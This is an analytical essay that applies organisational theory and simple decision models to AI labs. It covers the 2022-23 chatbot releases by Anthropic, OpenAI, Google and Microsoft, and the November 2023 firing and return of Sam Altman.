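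Decoupling is easiest where results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan point out that a customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate is defective. Users of an AI model find out within minutes whether it can fix their spreadsheet, but they may never learn whether it would have helped somebody make a weapon. A lab could therefore be strict about its performance targets and lax about its safety rules without anybody there planning it.

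Meyer and Rowan don't think decoupling is simply fraud, because people who publicly commit to a policy often work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed. A head of safety whom a lab hired mainly for appearances may still take the job seriously, recruit a team and start objecting to releases. A policy that began as ceremony would then give that team an advantage in internal bargaining.

They also recognize that powerful organizations shape rules as well as conform to them. Car manufacturers try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car, and their rivals then have to compete under those standards. If a lab's voluntary policy became the model for a law, other labs would have to adopt something like it. Someone who studied the labs only after the law passed would see coercion, even though the rule began as one company's choice.

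### Early and late adopters

The best-known evidence that organizations adopt the same reform for different reasons comes from American city government. In 1900 politicians in most cities gave municipal jobs to their supporters. Under civil service rules, cities instead hired people by merit, often through examinations, and could not dismiss them for political reasons. The sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied which cities adopted these rules between 1880 and 1935. At first, larger cities and those with a larger middle class were more likely to adopt them. Later, a city's characteristics predicted adoption much less well.

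Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the cities that adopted civil service early, up to about 1915, had specific problems it could solve. Later cities adopted it because it had become the accepted way to run a city. If labs follow the same pattern, the first company to publish a safety policy should have a particular need for it, perhaps because it has promised its staff or funders to be careful. By the tenth company, the decision should be hard to explain by anything about the company itself.

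However, this is an inference from what the data did not explain, and the late adopters may have had reasons that Tolbert and Zucker did not measure. Anzia and Trounstine (2024), in *Civil Service Adoption in America*, collected data on more than 1,000 municipal governments and found that cities with early firefighters' organizations were significantly more likely to adopt civil service in the first decades of the twentieth century. Firefighters had an interest in keeping their jobs after an election, and in Salem, Oregon, they dropped leaflets across the whole city in 1932 to promote the reform. Anzia and Trounstine admit that it is difficult to isolate one cause with these data, but their finding shows how outsiders could mistake internal politics for imitation. They might make the same mistake if a lab adopted a policy late because its safety researchers had campaigned for it for two years.

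### How copying can be rational

A careful decision-maker should sometimes copy others. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described what they called information cascades, in which people reasonably ignore their own evidence and follow those who went before them.

Suppose labs decide one after another whether to release a new kind of product. Releasing is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, and the two are equally likely before any testing. Each lab runs a private test that gives the correct answer 70% of the time, and the other labs see its decision but not its test result. Mistaken releases and mistaken delays are equally bad.

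Lab A's test favours release, so it releases. Lab B works out what A's result must have been. If B's own test favours waiting, the two results cancel out, and in that case assume that B trusts its own. B's release therefore reveals that its test was favourable too. Lab C's test says wait. The probability that releasing is right, given two favourable results and one unfavourable, is:

(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.147 ÷ 0.210 = 0.7

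C should release despite its own unfavourable test. It would also have released after a favourable one, so lab D learns nothing from C's decision. D is therefore in the same position C was in, and so is every lab after it.

Suppose the tests at C and the next seven labs all favour waiting. Anyone who saw all ten results, eight of them for waiting, would put the probability that releasing is right at about 0.6%. All ten labs release anyway. Each has reasoned correctly from what it could see, but the industry's apparent agreement is based on only the first two test results. When waiting is right, those two tests will both be misleading 9% of the time.

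Cascades are fragile for the same reason. If C had a better test that was right 90% of the time, and the result favored waiting, the probability that releasing was right would fall to about 0.38 and C would wait. Publishing the test results along with the decisions would also help, because D could then take C's result into account.

The result also depends on whether the labs' evidence is independent and on the stakes. If A and B had relied on the same benchmark, their releases would count as one piece of evidence, and C would be back at 0.5. If a mistaken release did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, a lab would need to be at least 80% sure before releasing. A's favourable test would not be enough, so A would wait whatever its test showed, and so would every later lab, which is also a cascade.

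An information cascade fits the strategy model as well as the imitation model, since every lab is choosing the option it has most reason to think best. A lab that follows the leaders for information should change its mind if it sees strong evidence that they were wrong, whereas one that copies them to look legitimate may carry on until they change course.

### Similar behaviour that isn't copying

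Labs can act alike because they respond separately to the same shock, rather than because they imitate one another. The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of a crowd of people who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Similarly, if a researcher publishes a trick that makes every major chatbot give dangerous instructions, three labs may add similar filters in the same week, and each would have done so without the other two. Comparing the dates is the way to check. A common shock should come before all the responses, and their order should depend on how quickly each lab works, not on which lab it imitates.

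A competitive reply is harder to distinguish from imitation because it is also a response to a rival. Suppose one lab launches a product and begins taking customers from another, which then rushes out its own. The second lab may have learned nothing about whether such products are safe or useful, but it now loses more by waiting, as in the game with two labs in the previous section. In imitation, the rival's move changes what a lab believes to be wise or proper, rather than what it stands to lose.

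Companies that don't compete for the same customers can help distinguish imitation from competition, because they have no reason to respond competitively but might still copy. The details of a response can help too. A lab that is losing business could lower its price or offer a quite different product, whereas a copy should resemble the original even in ways that no customer cares about.

Scholars have often been too quick to conclude that organizations were copying one another. In 1999 Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein examined how articles in leading journals had used *The Iron Cage Revisited*. They found that researchers had relied heavily on mimetic pressure and neglected coercive and normative pressure, even where those could have produced the same behaviour. So if three labs publish similar safety policies, the similarity alone is weak evidence of copying. The labs might be responding to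 the same regulator or have hired people who trained in the same place.

The theory also focuses on how organizations become alike, and Beckert (2010) notes that research in this tradition has paid less attention to how they come to differ. A study of the safety practices that labs share would miss any that only one lab adopted. Powell has made the related criticism that the 1983 article needs an equivalent theory of how established practices disappear. American cities rarely abolished civil service once they had it, but a lab can drop a safety promise by revising a document.

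### Timing, wording and depth

If labs imitate one another, they should adopt a practice in sequence, after a lab they regard as successful and without a new incident or law to prompt them. Later adopters should need less and less reason of their own. Many late adoptions do not by themselves show imitation. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them in 2025. Copying could explain that increase, but so could a new legal requirement.

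Wording may be better evidence, because the three pressures leave different traces. Under coercive pressure, a policy should repeat the terms of the law or contract behind it. Professional pressure should produce the language of the guides, and copying should produce the language of the lab that went first, including its odd choices. Suppose two companies divide risk into the same unusual set of five levels. Say that this had a probability of 0.5 if the second copied the first and 0.05 if it did not. An initial probability of 0.25 for copying would rise to about 0.77. It would rise much less if both companies could have found the five levels in a published template, and hardly at all if a regulator required them. (Anthropic's theory of a "race to the top", in which one lab's good practice leads rivals to match it, could work through any of these routes.)

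Theorists differ on how far imitation reaches into an organization's daily work. Meyer and Rowan expect it to stay mostly superficial. But *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* points out that DiMaggio and Powell's later work implies it should go much deeper, because in 1991 they described shared mental templates that leave people unable to imagine doing things another way. A lab that publishes a policy to calm its critics might therefore ignore it when it becomes inconvenient, while a lab whose researchers all learned the same testing method might apply it even where it doesn't suit the model.

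It would help to know whether a rule has ever delayed a release, how many people work on it and whether outsiders can check it, but the available evidence is more limited. The same update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. This is roughly what decoupling predicts if the visible promises were also easier to keep, although the companies may have kept some of their security work secret.

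The frameworks also vary a lot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic 49% for governance, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. The paper suggests, as one possible explanation, that companies with less capable models face less outside pressure to show that they manage risk well. These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could score well or badly regardless of how careful its engineers are.

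## Releasing the first chatbots, 2022 to 2023

Between the summer of 2022 and March 2023, four companies decided when to let the public use a new generation of chatbots. Anthropic had one first but kept it private. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and the next day Microsoft unveiled a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, in March. Several of these companies were reacting to one another, so the dates help separate strategy from imitation.

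### Anthropic keeps Claude private

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic was a startup of about 50 people. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a finished chatbot far more powerful than anything he had seen, and decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. Amodei knew that a release could make the company rich and famous, but he feared it would also start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

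In *Core views on AI safety*, an essay from March 8, 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than public products. Its researchers wanted to study the most powerful models because they thought the most serious dangers might appear only in those. They also didn't want their work to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

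Amodei later called the decision to hold Claude back in the summer of 2022 "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He said this in February 2026, when ChatGPT's value was well known. Perrigo puts the eventual cost at probably billions of dollars, but that overstates what Amodei knowingly gave up, because nobody knew at the time of the decision how much ChatGPT would be worth.

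Amodei has compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, but a lab that faced those payoffs and cared about nothing else would have released Claude. Either he cared enough about avoiding a race to accept a loss, which would be conviction, or he expected to lose little by waiting, which would be ordinary strategy. A research company of 50 people may also not have been ready to run a popular product, although Amodei did not give this as a reason.

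### OpenAI launches ChatGPT in two weeks

Kevin Roose described the origins of ChatGPT in a New York Times column that Picciano (2023) reproduced in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*. OpenAI's staff had spent 2022 preparing a much stronger model, GPT-4, which they planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November an executive told them to release a chatbot within two weeks. They updated an unreleased OpenAI chatbot that ran on an improved version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and released it as ChatGPT thirteen days later.

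Roose's sources gave two reasons for the change of plan. Some executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. They also thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. Both reasons are strategic. They are more credible than they would be in a press release because they came from anonymous insiders while the company declined to comment.

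Strategy therefore explains quite well why the launch moved from early 2023 to November 2022. Routine explains it less well, because the staff already had a schedule and the executives overrode it. Routine does help explain why they released the chatbot they already had. Imitation would have made an earlier launch less likely, because Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months before and Meta had withdrawn another AI project, Galactica, after three days.

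The claim that OpenAI launched ChatGPT to transform the industry is much stronger, because it requires somebody at the company to have foreseen the effect. The evidence mostly suggests that nobody did. According to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes, employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Roose also found that some employees had expected a chatbot built on a two-year-old model to seem boring.

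The bets show what the staff expected, but Altman may have expected something else. Still, he does not seem to have planned for ChatGPT's success. Executives who foresaw tens of millions of users would probably have secured more computing power, and ChatGPT often went down because it ran out. They might also have planned how to pay for the service. Each conversation cost OpenAI a few cents, there were no advertisements, and the company did not announce a $20 monthly subscription until about two months after the launch. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted in December that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he worried that too much excitement would provoke regulators.

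OpenAI's executives knew that the product had faults. Altman warned users in December that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. Earlier that year OpenAI had fitted its image generator, DALL-E 2, with many safeguards, which Altman and some other executives considered heavy-handed. The company gave ChatGPT more freedom to discuss politics, sex and religion. This change could have resulted from an internal argument that the stricter side lost, but the evidence for bargaining is weak because Roose does not report that anyone defended the stricter approach or objected to the launch.

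The board apparently had no part in the decision. Helen Toner, then a director, said in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Toner was explaining why the board had later tried to remove Altman, so she had a motive to choose examples that made him look secretive. But her claim is specific, and it fits The Atlantic's report that many employees not directly involved, including some working on safety, did not notice the launch.

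Toner offered the episode as an example of Altman withholding information. Altman may have thought a modest demonstration of an old model wasn't worth the board's time, which is plausible given the low expectations inside OpenAI. Either way, the executives could launch a product without telling the directors who were supposed to oversee them, so the board could not weigh the risks beforehand.

### Google and Microsoft respond

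Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, and had let a small number of people try it. In December 2022 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, said Google's models were just as capable as OpenAI's. According to AI News, they said Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because its reputation was at risk. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, later said Google had hesitated because it didn't think the technology was ready for a product, ITPro reported in *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*.

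Google soon became less cautious. Pichai declared a "code red" in December and invited the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help review its plans. A New York Times report in the Khaleej Times, based partly on an internal slide presentation, describes changes to Google's review process. Through a fast track called the "Green Lane", Google pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. It would also find ways for product teams to conduct their own reviews, and it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for a planned demonstration of a search chatbot, but for other products Google would try to reduce hateful, dangerous and false content rather than prevent it.

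Google scores products on several measures before release. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told reviewers in December that engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety. But she suggested that 80 or 85%, instead of 99%, might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. This comes from *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal and based on accounts from 18 current and former workers and internal documents.

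The executives had plenty of warning about Bard. One employee who tested it found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another found that its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted an internal message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, asking Google not to launch Bard. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard was not ready.

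People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai said that she added to its list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch. In both accounts, the reviewers had no veto. The January layoffs had also weakened their position by removing at least three members of the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programs. The internal politics model explains who lost the argument over Bard but not the date of its release, because the reviewers lost ground after ChatGPT had changed what the executives wanted.

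Google may have been defending its search business, or it may have copied OpenAI because it no longer knew what was wise. If it was defending search, it would have hurried most where a rival threatened search. If it was imitating OpenAI, it would have adopted new standards and copied OpenAI even where it had no customers to lose.

The timing of Bard's announcement supports the defensive explanation. Google's search business was worth $149 billion, and many of its executives saw ChatGPT as an urgent threat. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* notes that Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT appeared and one day before Microsoft's event. If Google's executives knew Microsoft's date, this timing was perhaps three times as likely under defence as under imitation, which would raise the probability of defence from 0.5 to 0.75. Google also believed its own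 models were as good as OpenAI's, so it didn't need a rival to show it what to build. Google's later effort to make clear that Bard was not search counts against this explanation, although the company might have been trying to lower expectations about accuracy.

Other evidence suggests imitation. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an "experiment". This belief was new, and OpenAI had just had a huge success with something it called a research preview. Google also planned to unveil more than 20 products, including a phone wallpaper maker and a tool for displaying shoes in 3D, which would do little to protect search. The Decoder reported that one employee described "great insecurity about any AI-related initiative".

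But some of these products were not a response to ChatGPT. A panel of Google executives reviewed plans for several of them less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and one was the third version of an existing app. Google's teams had presumably been working on them for months, so the long list partly reflects ordinary routine.

The Chinese search company Baidu is a useful comparison because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China and so could not take Baidu's customers there directly. Yet Roose reported that Baidu was preparing a similar chatbot for March. That looks more like imitation than defence, unless Baidu was trying to get ahead of Chinese competitors who might do the same. For Google, defence seems to me to explain Bard's timing better, while imitation helps explain the "experiment" label and the pressure to put AI into everything.

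Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later anyway, as City AM reported in *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. He had an obvious reason to say this, but the claim is believable given what Google had already built. ChatGPT may therefore have affected when Google launched and what standards it applied more than whether it launched at all. Quartz reports that Google gave its team 100 days to build a competitor, which left little time for reviewers to find problems and engineers to fix them.

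Microsoft's decision is easier to explain. In January 2023 it had agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI (Fortune, 2023), which gave it a stake in the technology's success. It had far less search business to protect than Google, so although a mistake-prone chatbot could embarrass it, it had a chance to win customers from a much larger rival with a good one. It also had direct access to OpenAI's technology, so it did not need to copy it. Its executives may have felt safer than Google's. A New Yorker article excerpted by Readwise describes a procedure for adding safeguards that Microsoft and OpenAI believed would let them be ambitious without risking calamity. The article mainly concerns later products, so it is only indirect evidence about Bing.

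### Anthropic after ChatGPT

In *Core views*, Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Anthropic thus tied the timing to what other companies had released. This fits Amodei's fear of starting a race, because keeping Claude private could no longer prevent one after OpenAI had started it. If he had been waiting for safety tests to finish, the release date should have depended on the tests.

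Ordinary competition would also have led Anthropic to release Claude. Anthropic was reportedly trying to raise $300 million in early 2023, and investors presumably found a company with a product more attractive. To tell the two motives apart, we would need to know whether Anthropic would have kept Claude private if ChatGPT had failed.

At best, Anthropic's restraint postponed the race by a few months. If it had released Claude at the end of August 2022, and Google had responded in the same 68 days it took to respond to ChatGPT, Google's announcement would have come in early November instead of February. The delay would have allowed only a little extra time for safety research.

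Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, also did nothing to reassure OpenAI, because the decision was private. OpenAI's executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. If they had heard about Claude but not about the decision to wait, they may even have hurried to release their own. Some outsiders suspect that this happened, but it remains a guess.

Anthropic did gain credibility. Perrigo found that many people in the AI safety community trusted Amodei more because he had held Claude back. The Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* reported that in October 2023 Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" they associated with ChatGPT's release. Their paper was about costly signals, meaning actions that would involve too great a sacrifice for someone who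 was only pretending. ChatGPT's success made Anthropic's delay a more convincing signal, because it showed how much the company had missed by waiting.

People still dispute what Anthropic had promised. Some who discussed its plans with Amodei, reportedly including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, came away believing that it would build frontier models for research but release only models that did not advance the public frontier. Some Anthropic employees later said this had been a general aim, never a commitment.

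The wording of *Core views* supports the employees' side, though it doesn't show what Amodei told people in private. Anthropic said that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which is not a promise to stay behind. It also warned that too much caution would leave safety researchers with outdated models. It said the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed but did not say it had closed, which suggests that Anthropic was willing to release a model still somewhat ahead of the others.

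The dispute became more serious in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. If Amodei had promised not to push the frontier, Anthropic broke that promise. But he may only have described a plan to avoid starting a race, and ChatGPT had already defeated much of that plan's purpose, although critics can fairly reply that a race can still speed up or slow down after it starts. Because the understanding was private, critics had no text to hold him to. In *Core views*, Anthropic said it also planned to publish commitments to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards.

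## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, less than a year after they learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. By Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to fire him were giving up their seats. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they also needed the company's staff and its main investor to accept the decision, and neither did.

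Much of the evidence comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in April and May 2026. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The court therefore never had to decide whether Altman had misled his board, but several people involved had described the events under oath.

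### Five days

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, said in an October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. After several departures, the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors. The independent directors were Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

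The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

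Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. It named Murati interim chief executive and said that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. Brockman quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three others had left too, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki.

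That weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over leadership of OpenAI, that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner disputes his account. The Marketing AI Institute quotes her as saying that she did not make the call happen and that the others did not support a merger.

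On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. By then Murati and Altman were exchanging messages about how to bring him back, and they sent 78 in 14 hours. In one, she told him things were "directionally very bad".

On Monday Microsoft said it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and it offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. More than 750 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to leave. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever later testified he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that even Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence against Altman.

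On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor (a former co-head of the software company Salesforce) and Larry Summers (a former US Treasury secretary). The new board promised an independent review of what had happened, and Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. The internal politics model predicts this kind of compromise, in which each side gives up something it wanted.

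### What the directors held against Altman

One complaint concerned the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. In Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati testifies that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. A lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

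The model was GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer presented a more serious version to an expert witness, in which Altman released the model with no safety review, according to the Piedmont Exedra. In Murati's version, the review took place, and the complaint is about what Altman said. Her version is better evidence because she was describing her own actions, while the expert was giving an opinion on facts the lawyer had asked him to assume.

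The directors also objected to a test of GPT-4 in India, where Microsoft had released a version through Bing before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. An employee stopped McCauley as she left a board meeting and told her about the test, according to a New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for very advanced AI, testified that the model did not present a huge risk, but that she wanted the company to get used to following its safety procedures before it had a model that did, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

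According to the same report, after Toner published her article praising Anthropic, Altman also lied to a director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and had supported it at least once, so she was at some risk of losing her seat.

Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He accepted that trust had broken down and that there had been "a big difference of opinion". The New Yorker reported that, according to people on a call shortly after the firing, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception and he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman says he does not remember this.

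The evidence against Altman came from fewer independent sources than it seemed to. Toner testified that concerns from two senior executives had influenced the board. But much of Sutskever's memo repeated what Murati had told him, including the whole section on the deployment safety board. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, so the directors effectively had one witness to that dispute, Murati. Sutskever also had some complaints of his own, including that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

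Both executives now run rival companies, which gives them a reason to criticize Altman. Sutskever also has a reason to protect OpenAI, because he still has a financial interest in it and thinks it is probably paying his legal fees. His admission that he relied on second-hand information is believable partly because it makes him look careless.

### Why the votes were not enough

| Player | What they wanted | Power |
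|---|---|---|
| Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo | A chief executive they could oversee | Three of six votes, but no equity |
| Sutskever | Altman's removal, then the company's survival | The deciding vote and his standing as a scientist |
| Altman and Brockman | Their jobs back and a different board | Support from staff and from Microsoft |
| Murati | Better management, then a stable company | First-hand information and, for two days, the top job |
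| Employees | Altman's return and, presumably, valuable shares | The ability to resign together |
| Microsoft | Continued access to OpenAI's technology and researchers | Money, computing power and job offers |

The directors could choose the chief executive but could not make employees work for that person. They also could not replace Microsoft, which supplied much of the for-profit business's computing power and held 49% of it, according to Crouse (2023) in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*. Microsoft therefore had influence without a seat on the board.

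An employee who resigned alone would have given up a lot and barely affected the board. The letter let hundreds of people threaten to resign together, and Microsoft's offer meant they would lose less if they did. Employees also had money at stake, because the firing coincided with a tender offer in which they could sell some of their shares for cash. Altman presented Microsoft as the fallback. In his message to staff on his return, which OpenAI published, he thanked Microsoft's executives for being ready to take everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal".

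The employees' threat to leave changed the directors' choice, as an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a director values OpenAI at 10 with a new chief executive and its staff, 4 with Altman back in charge, and 0 without its staff. If the staff will leave with probability p, refusing to reinstate Altman is worth 10 × (1 − p), which is better than reinstating him only while p is below 0.6. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so he might have put p at 0.1, which makes refusing worth 9. By Monday p might have been 0.8, which makes refusing worth 2, less than the 4 from reinstating Altman.

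The threat works only on someone who wants the company to survive. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that this could be consistent with its mission. If a director values an empty OpenAI at 5, standing firm is worth 10 × (1 − p) + 5p, or 10 − 5p, which never falls below 5, so no number of signatures would persuade that director to take Altman back. But Microsoft's offer weakened the case for letting OpenAI collapse, because its employees would have continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit board had no authority.

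The directors also failed to use their best information. They accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving examples, so employees had to take the accusation on trust. Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati could have told her colleagues that her complaints had influenced the decision, but she did not. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out, without realizing that she could influence them.

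Murati may have been more consistent than this suggests. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She had given Altman a written list of complaints about his management in September 2022, so her criticism did not necessarily mean she wanted him fired. The directors seem to have counted her as an ally because she agreed with them about the problem.

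Krasner's objection that a leader picks most of the other players also applies here. Altman could not dismiss the directors by himself, but he had led the executives and staff who now backed him.

### Whether the board acted rationally

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review says that the old board acted within its discretion but rushed, without notifying important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also says that the board did not expect the firing to destabilize the company. These findings seem hard to reconcile with a carefully calculated decision.

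Some of the haste makes sense, though. If Altman could make the discussions disappear, as Sutskever feared, warning him or Microsoft, which might have told him, would have been a mistake. The directors also risked losing their majority of four votes out of six, because the board would have split three to three if an ally of Altman had replaced Toner. Altman was already discussing her removal, so waiting for a full inquiry might have meant never acting.

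Secrecy does not explain why the directors had so little ready for Friday afternoon. They could have prepared examples for the staff and asked Murati for a firm commitment before announcing her as interim chief executive. Toner testified that Murati did not want the job unless the board could legitimize its decision. Sutskever's memo suggested several people the directors might talk to, but he did not recall discussing with the directors whether to talk to them. A board that expected resistance might also have waited for the tender offer to close, although that would have given Altman more time to change the board.

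The rational actor model therefore explains the secrecy and speed better than it explains the lack of a plan. Limited rationality explains more, because four people with little time and one main source settled on the first option that seemed good enough and mistook employees' silence for indifference. Sutskever blamed the board's inexperience. Some directors may have been inexperienced, but D'Angelo was a chief executive.

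Routine and imitation explain little of the firing. OpenAI had no standard procedure for removing a founder, and no rival lab had removed one recently enough for OpenAI to copy. Conviction explains why Sutskever held his view of Altman for a year, but not why, within days of the firing, he signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

### Whether safety was the cause

According to the WilmerHale summary, the decision to fire Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor from worries about the pace of development. The directors who commissioned the review had good reason to prefer this finding, since they owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never published a full report. But Murati, whose testimony was very damaging to Altman, also testified that her problem with him was not about safety but "about Sam creating chaos", according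 to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

If the directors had feared a particular model, they would probably have tried to delay it before firing anyone, and none of these accounts mentions such an attempt. Their first choice to replace Altman already ran the company's research, product and safety work, so they do not seem to have wanted a sharp change of direction. The merger talks with Anthropic are weak evidence that they did, because the talks came after the firing and the participants disagree about who wanted them.

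Safety still mattered, because it was the reason the directors needed to trust Altman. McCauley told the court that the directors' job was to oversee the business and that they could not be confident in the information they received. She also expected the stakes to get much higher. Murati told Altman during the crisis that the directors did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match or surpass people at most tasks). They may have thought every existing model was safe enough and still doubted that Altman would tell them about one that was not. The India test worried them for this reason, even though the model was not very dangerous.

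### What changed afterwards

The Nightly's *Sam Altman's back* reports that the old board had included academics and researchers, while the new directors came mostly from business and technology. Campbell testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience. In March 2024 the board added three more directors, a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline could have helped with a case like the India test, which the directors discovered by accident. Zico Kolter, who now chairs the board's safety committee, joined later that year. He testified in 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that he had not seen the company put profit first.

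OpenAI's safety researchers did less well. In 2023 the company had set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to keep far more capable AI under human control. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One of the team's researchers said most of this was on the oldest machines. OpenAI denies that it reserved the better hardware for products that made money.

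The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI already had. The team's share would have fallen as the company bought more. But the total would have had to grow tenfold for 20% to become 2%, or twentyfold for it to become 1%, so growth alone seems unlikely to explain the gap in the short time the team existed. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

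In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked. Campbell left because she saw no other job there that would let her continue the same work. Sutskever also left that year, although he said he was leaving to pursue a new idea. Murati resigned in September, when OpenAI was planning to convert fully into a for-profit company (Fortune, 2024).

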